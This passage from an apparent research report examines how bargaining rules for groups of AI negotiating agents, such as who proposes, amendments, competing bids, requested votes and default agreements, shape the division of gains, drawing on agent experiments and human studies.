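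Developers can add rules like these as extensions, as Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2A Extensions*. An agent announces which extensions it supports, and a client can require agents to support specific ones. A large buyer could therefore insist on a format that reserves the final offer for itself, though this is an inference from how extensions work, not a reported case.

Platforms can also gain power from the order in which they handle messages. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) points out that agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but none of these determines who gets a scarce resource. On blockchains, whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions and can profit from it. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes a shared system for routing messages between people's personal agents. In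 principle, its operator could favour some agents by delivering their offers first.

The people or companies that agents represent, called their principals, mostly set limits. Under AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, a customer who is present sees the finished checkout and approves it. This is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the fallback is no purchase. A customer who will be absent can approve conditions in advance, and PayPal gives budget, product category and timing as examples. A budget limits what the agent may accept but does not give it the right to make the last offer.

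A principal also has to keep its limit secret, since a seller who learns the buyer's maximum can charge exactly that. The MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent could pay up to $94 for a tent and had to hide that limit from suppliers. The developers wrote a test that searched the agent's messages for private figures, and it had to compare numerical values instead of text because the model once wrote a figure as "9.168k".

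### Sharing the right to propose

Drawing the proposer at random only once gives each agent an equal chance at the larger share, but the division stays unequal. Drawing a new proposer after every failed offer makes the division itself more equal. Suppose the three agents have a fallback of 0 and two rounds in which to agree. Each expects an average of 33.3 from the second round, so the first proposer must offer the others 33.3 each and keeps 33.3. If waiting a round reduces every payoff by a tenth, the others will accept 30 each and the proposer keeps 40. A single offer with a fallback of 30 each would produce the same division.

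A fixed rotation is less effective in theory, because it gives the whole advantage to the last proposer if delay costs nothing.

The evidence from agents is not a direct test of these predictions. In two-party bargaining, Liang and Xu found that who went first had no detectable effect on the number of rounds or on the share of the possible gain left after losses from delay. But both sides could make counter-offers in every negotiation, so there was no case with a fixed agenda-setter for comparison.

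Sharing the right to propose also has drawbacks. It takes more rounds, and an agent that wants the talks to fail also gets a turn. Without an agenda-setter, a group may struggle to settle on one plan. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports a task in which three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same assignment of five jobs. They succeeded once in 24 attempts. The model was small and the experiment had a programming flaw, so this is only weak evidence that the lack of an agenda-setter caused the failures.

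### Amendments and competing proposals

An amendment rule lets a responder change a proposal before the final vote. The best evidence on its effect comes from Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer's experiments with students, in which proposers kept less for themselves when another member could amend the proposal.

The drawback is that the advantage can pass to whoever amends last. If agent 2 can rewrite agent 1's plan and nobody can rewrite agent 2's version, agent 2 makes the real take-it-or-leave-it offer. Kaesberg's consensus protocols have a similar weakness. Agents revise one another's answers until enough of them agree, and then the last agent writes the final version. If the agents were rivals, the last one could add terms the others had not approved, unless they voted again on the final text.

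Another remedy is to collect several proposals before choosing one. In the MACH Alliance prototype, the buyer's agent negotiated with three suppliers at once and accepted nothing until all of them had given a final answer. Without this rule, the first supplier to reply would have won the order, much as the first proposal usually won in Microsoft's simulated market. In the standard run, the rule let the buyer choose an offer of $91.68 over one of $92.24.

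Competition also gives the buyer a better fallback during the talks, because the buyer can cite a rival's price. In earlier runs without a competitive supplier, the buyer paid $91.88 on average and its full $94 limit in three of 20 runs. The prototype did not measure how much the waiting rule saved by itself. Waiting did not reveal the lowest possible price, since the supplier that offered $92.24 would have accepted $86.

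Collecting proposals delays the decision. Aldridge describes a similar trade-off on stock exchanges that process orders in batches. Batching removes the advantage of being slightly faster, but new information takes longer to affect prices. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. A negotiating agent also needs a deadline for replies, or one silent supplier could hold up the whole purchase. If agents vote on the competing proposals, they need a rule for ties, and a default like Kaesberg's would restore the first agent's advantage.

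### A vote on any plan a responder requests

Under a different rule, the setter would keep the right to propose, but a responder could demand a vote on its own plan. The case for this rule comes from Ali's 60 final games, in which every requested plan would have helped all three groups but most never reached a vote.

Ali did not run any games in which a request led to a vote, so the benefit is inferred. The requested plans would probably have passed, since the voters approved every such plan that the setter offered. But the rule would not have helped in the earlier unanimity games with GPT-4.1, because the other representatives never suggested the workable compromise.

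This rule also transfers some of the setter's advantage to the responder. In the previous section's game, the requested plan would have given the setter's group 6 points less than the other compromise, and the requesting group 11 points more. When agents can propose any division, a responder has reason to ask for more. With 100 points and a fallback of 30 each, it would request 40 for itself and become the setter. If several responders can make requests, the system also needs a rule for which plan to vote on first.

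### Keeping the last agreement

A developer can also leave the proposal right unchanged and improve the fallback, for example by keeping the previous agreement in force until the parties replace it. The setter then cannot threaten to leave the others with nothing if they refuse an offer. The strongest evidence again comes from people. When Oregon guaranteed school districts their previous year's spending, setters became less able to win large budgets.

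The same idea could work within a single negotiation. The agents could keep the first package that gets enough votes as the fallback while they look for a better one. This might have preserved the workable packages that GPT-4 found and then abandoned in Abdelnabi and colleagues' game. Nobody has tested this version, and agents might bargain differently if their early suggestions could become binding.

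If every agent must agree to each change, none has to accept less than the provisional package gives it. Under majority rule, the theory of repeated proposals implies that a sole agenda setter can move the provisional package step by step towards the one it most prefers, leaving some agents worse off along the way.

The main drawback of keeping the old agreement as the default is deadlock when that agreement suits one party too well. Suppose it gives agent A 60 points and B and C 20 each, and a new plan would give all three 50. The total would rise from 100 to 150, but A would lose 10 points and can veto the change. The old agreement therefore remains unless B and C can transfer points to A. If together they gave A slightly more than 10, all three agents would gain.

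In an extreme case, the adversarial version of the game by Abdelnabi and colleagues, one party gets more from no deal than from any package. A package needs the support of only five of the six parties, so an ordinary party cannot block it alone. But once one party is certain to refuse, each of the other five has a veto. The party that prefers no deal was instructed to turn one of them against the deal.

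An expiry date would also end the deadlock, because A could no longer count on its 60 points. But if nothing replaces the expired agreement, the fallback drops to 0 for everyone, and a sole setter could offer the others almost nothing, as in the first row of the earlier table. If the resource can be divided without a deal, a developer could instead set the fallback after expiry at 30 points each. That would remove A's reason to block the new plan and still protect B and C from a setter who wanted everything.
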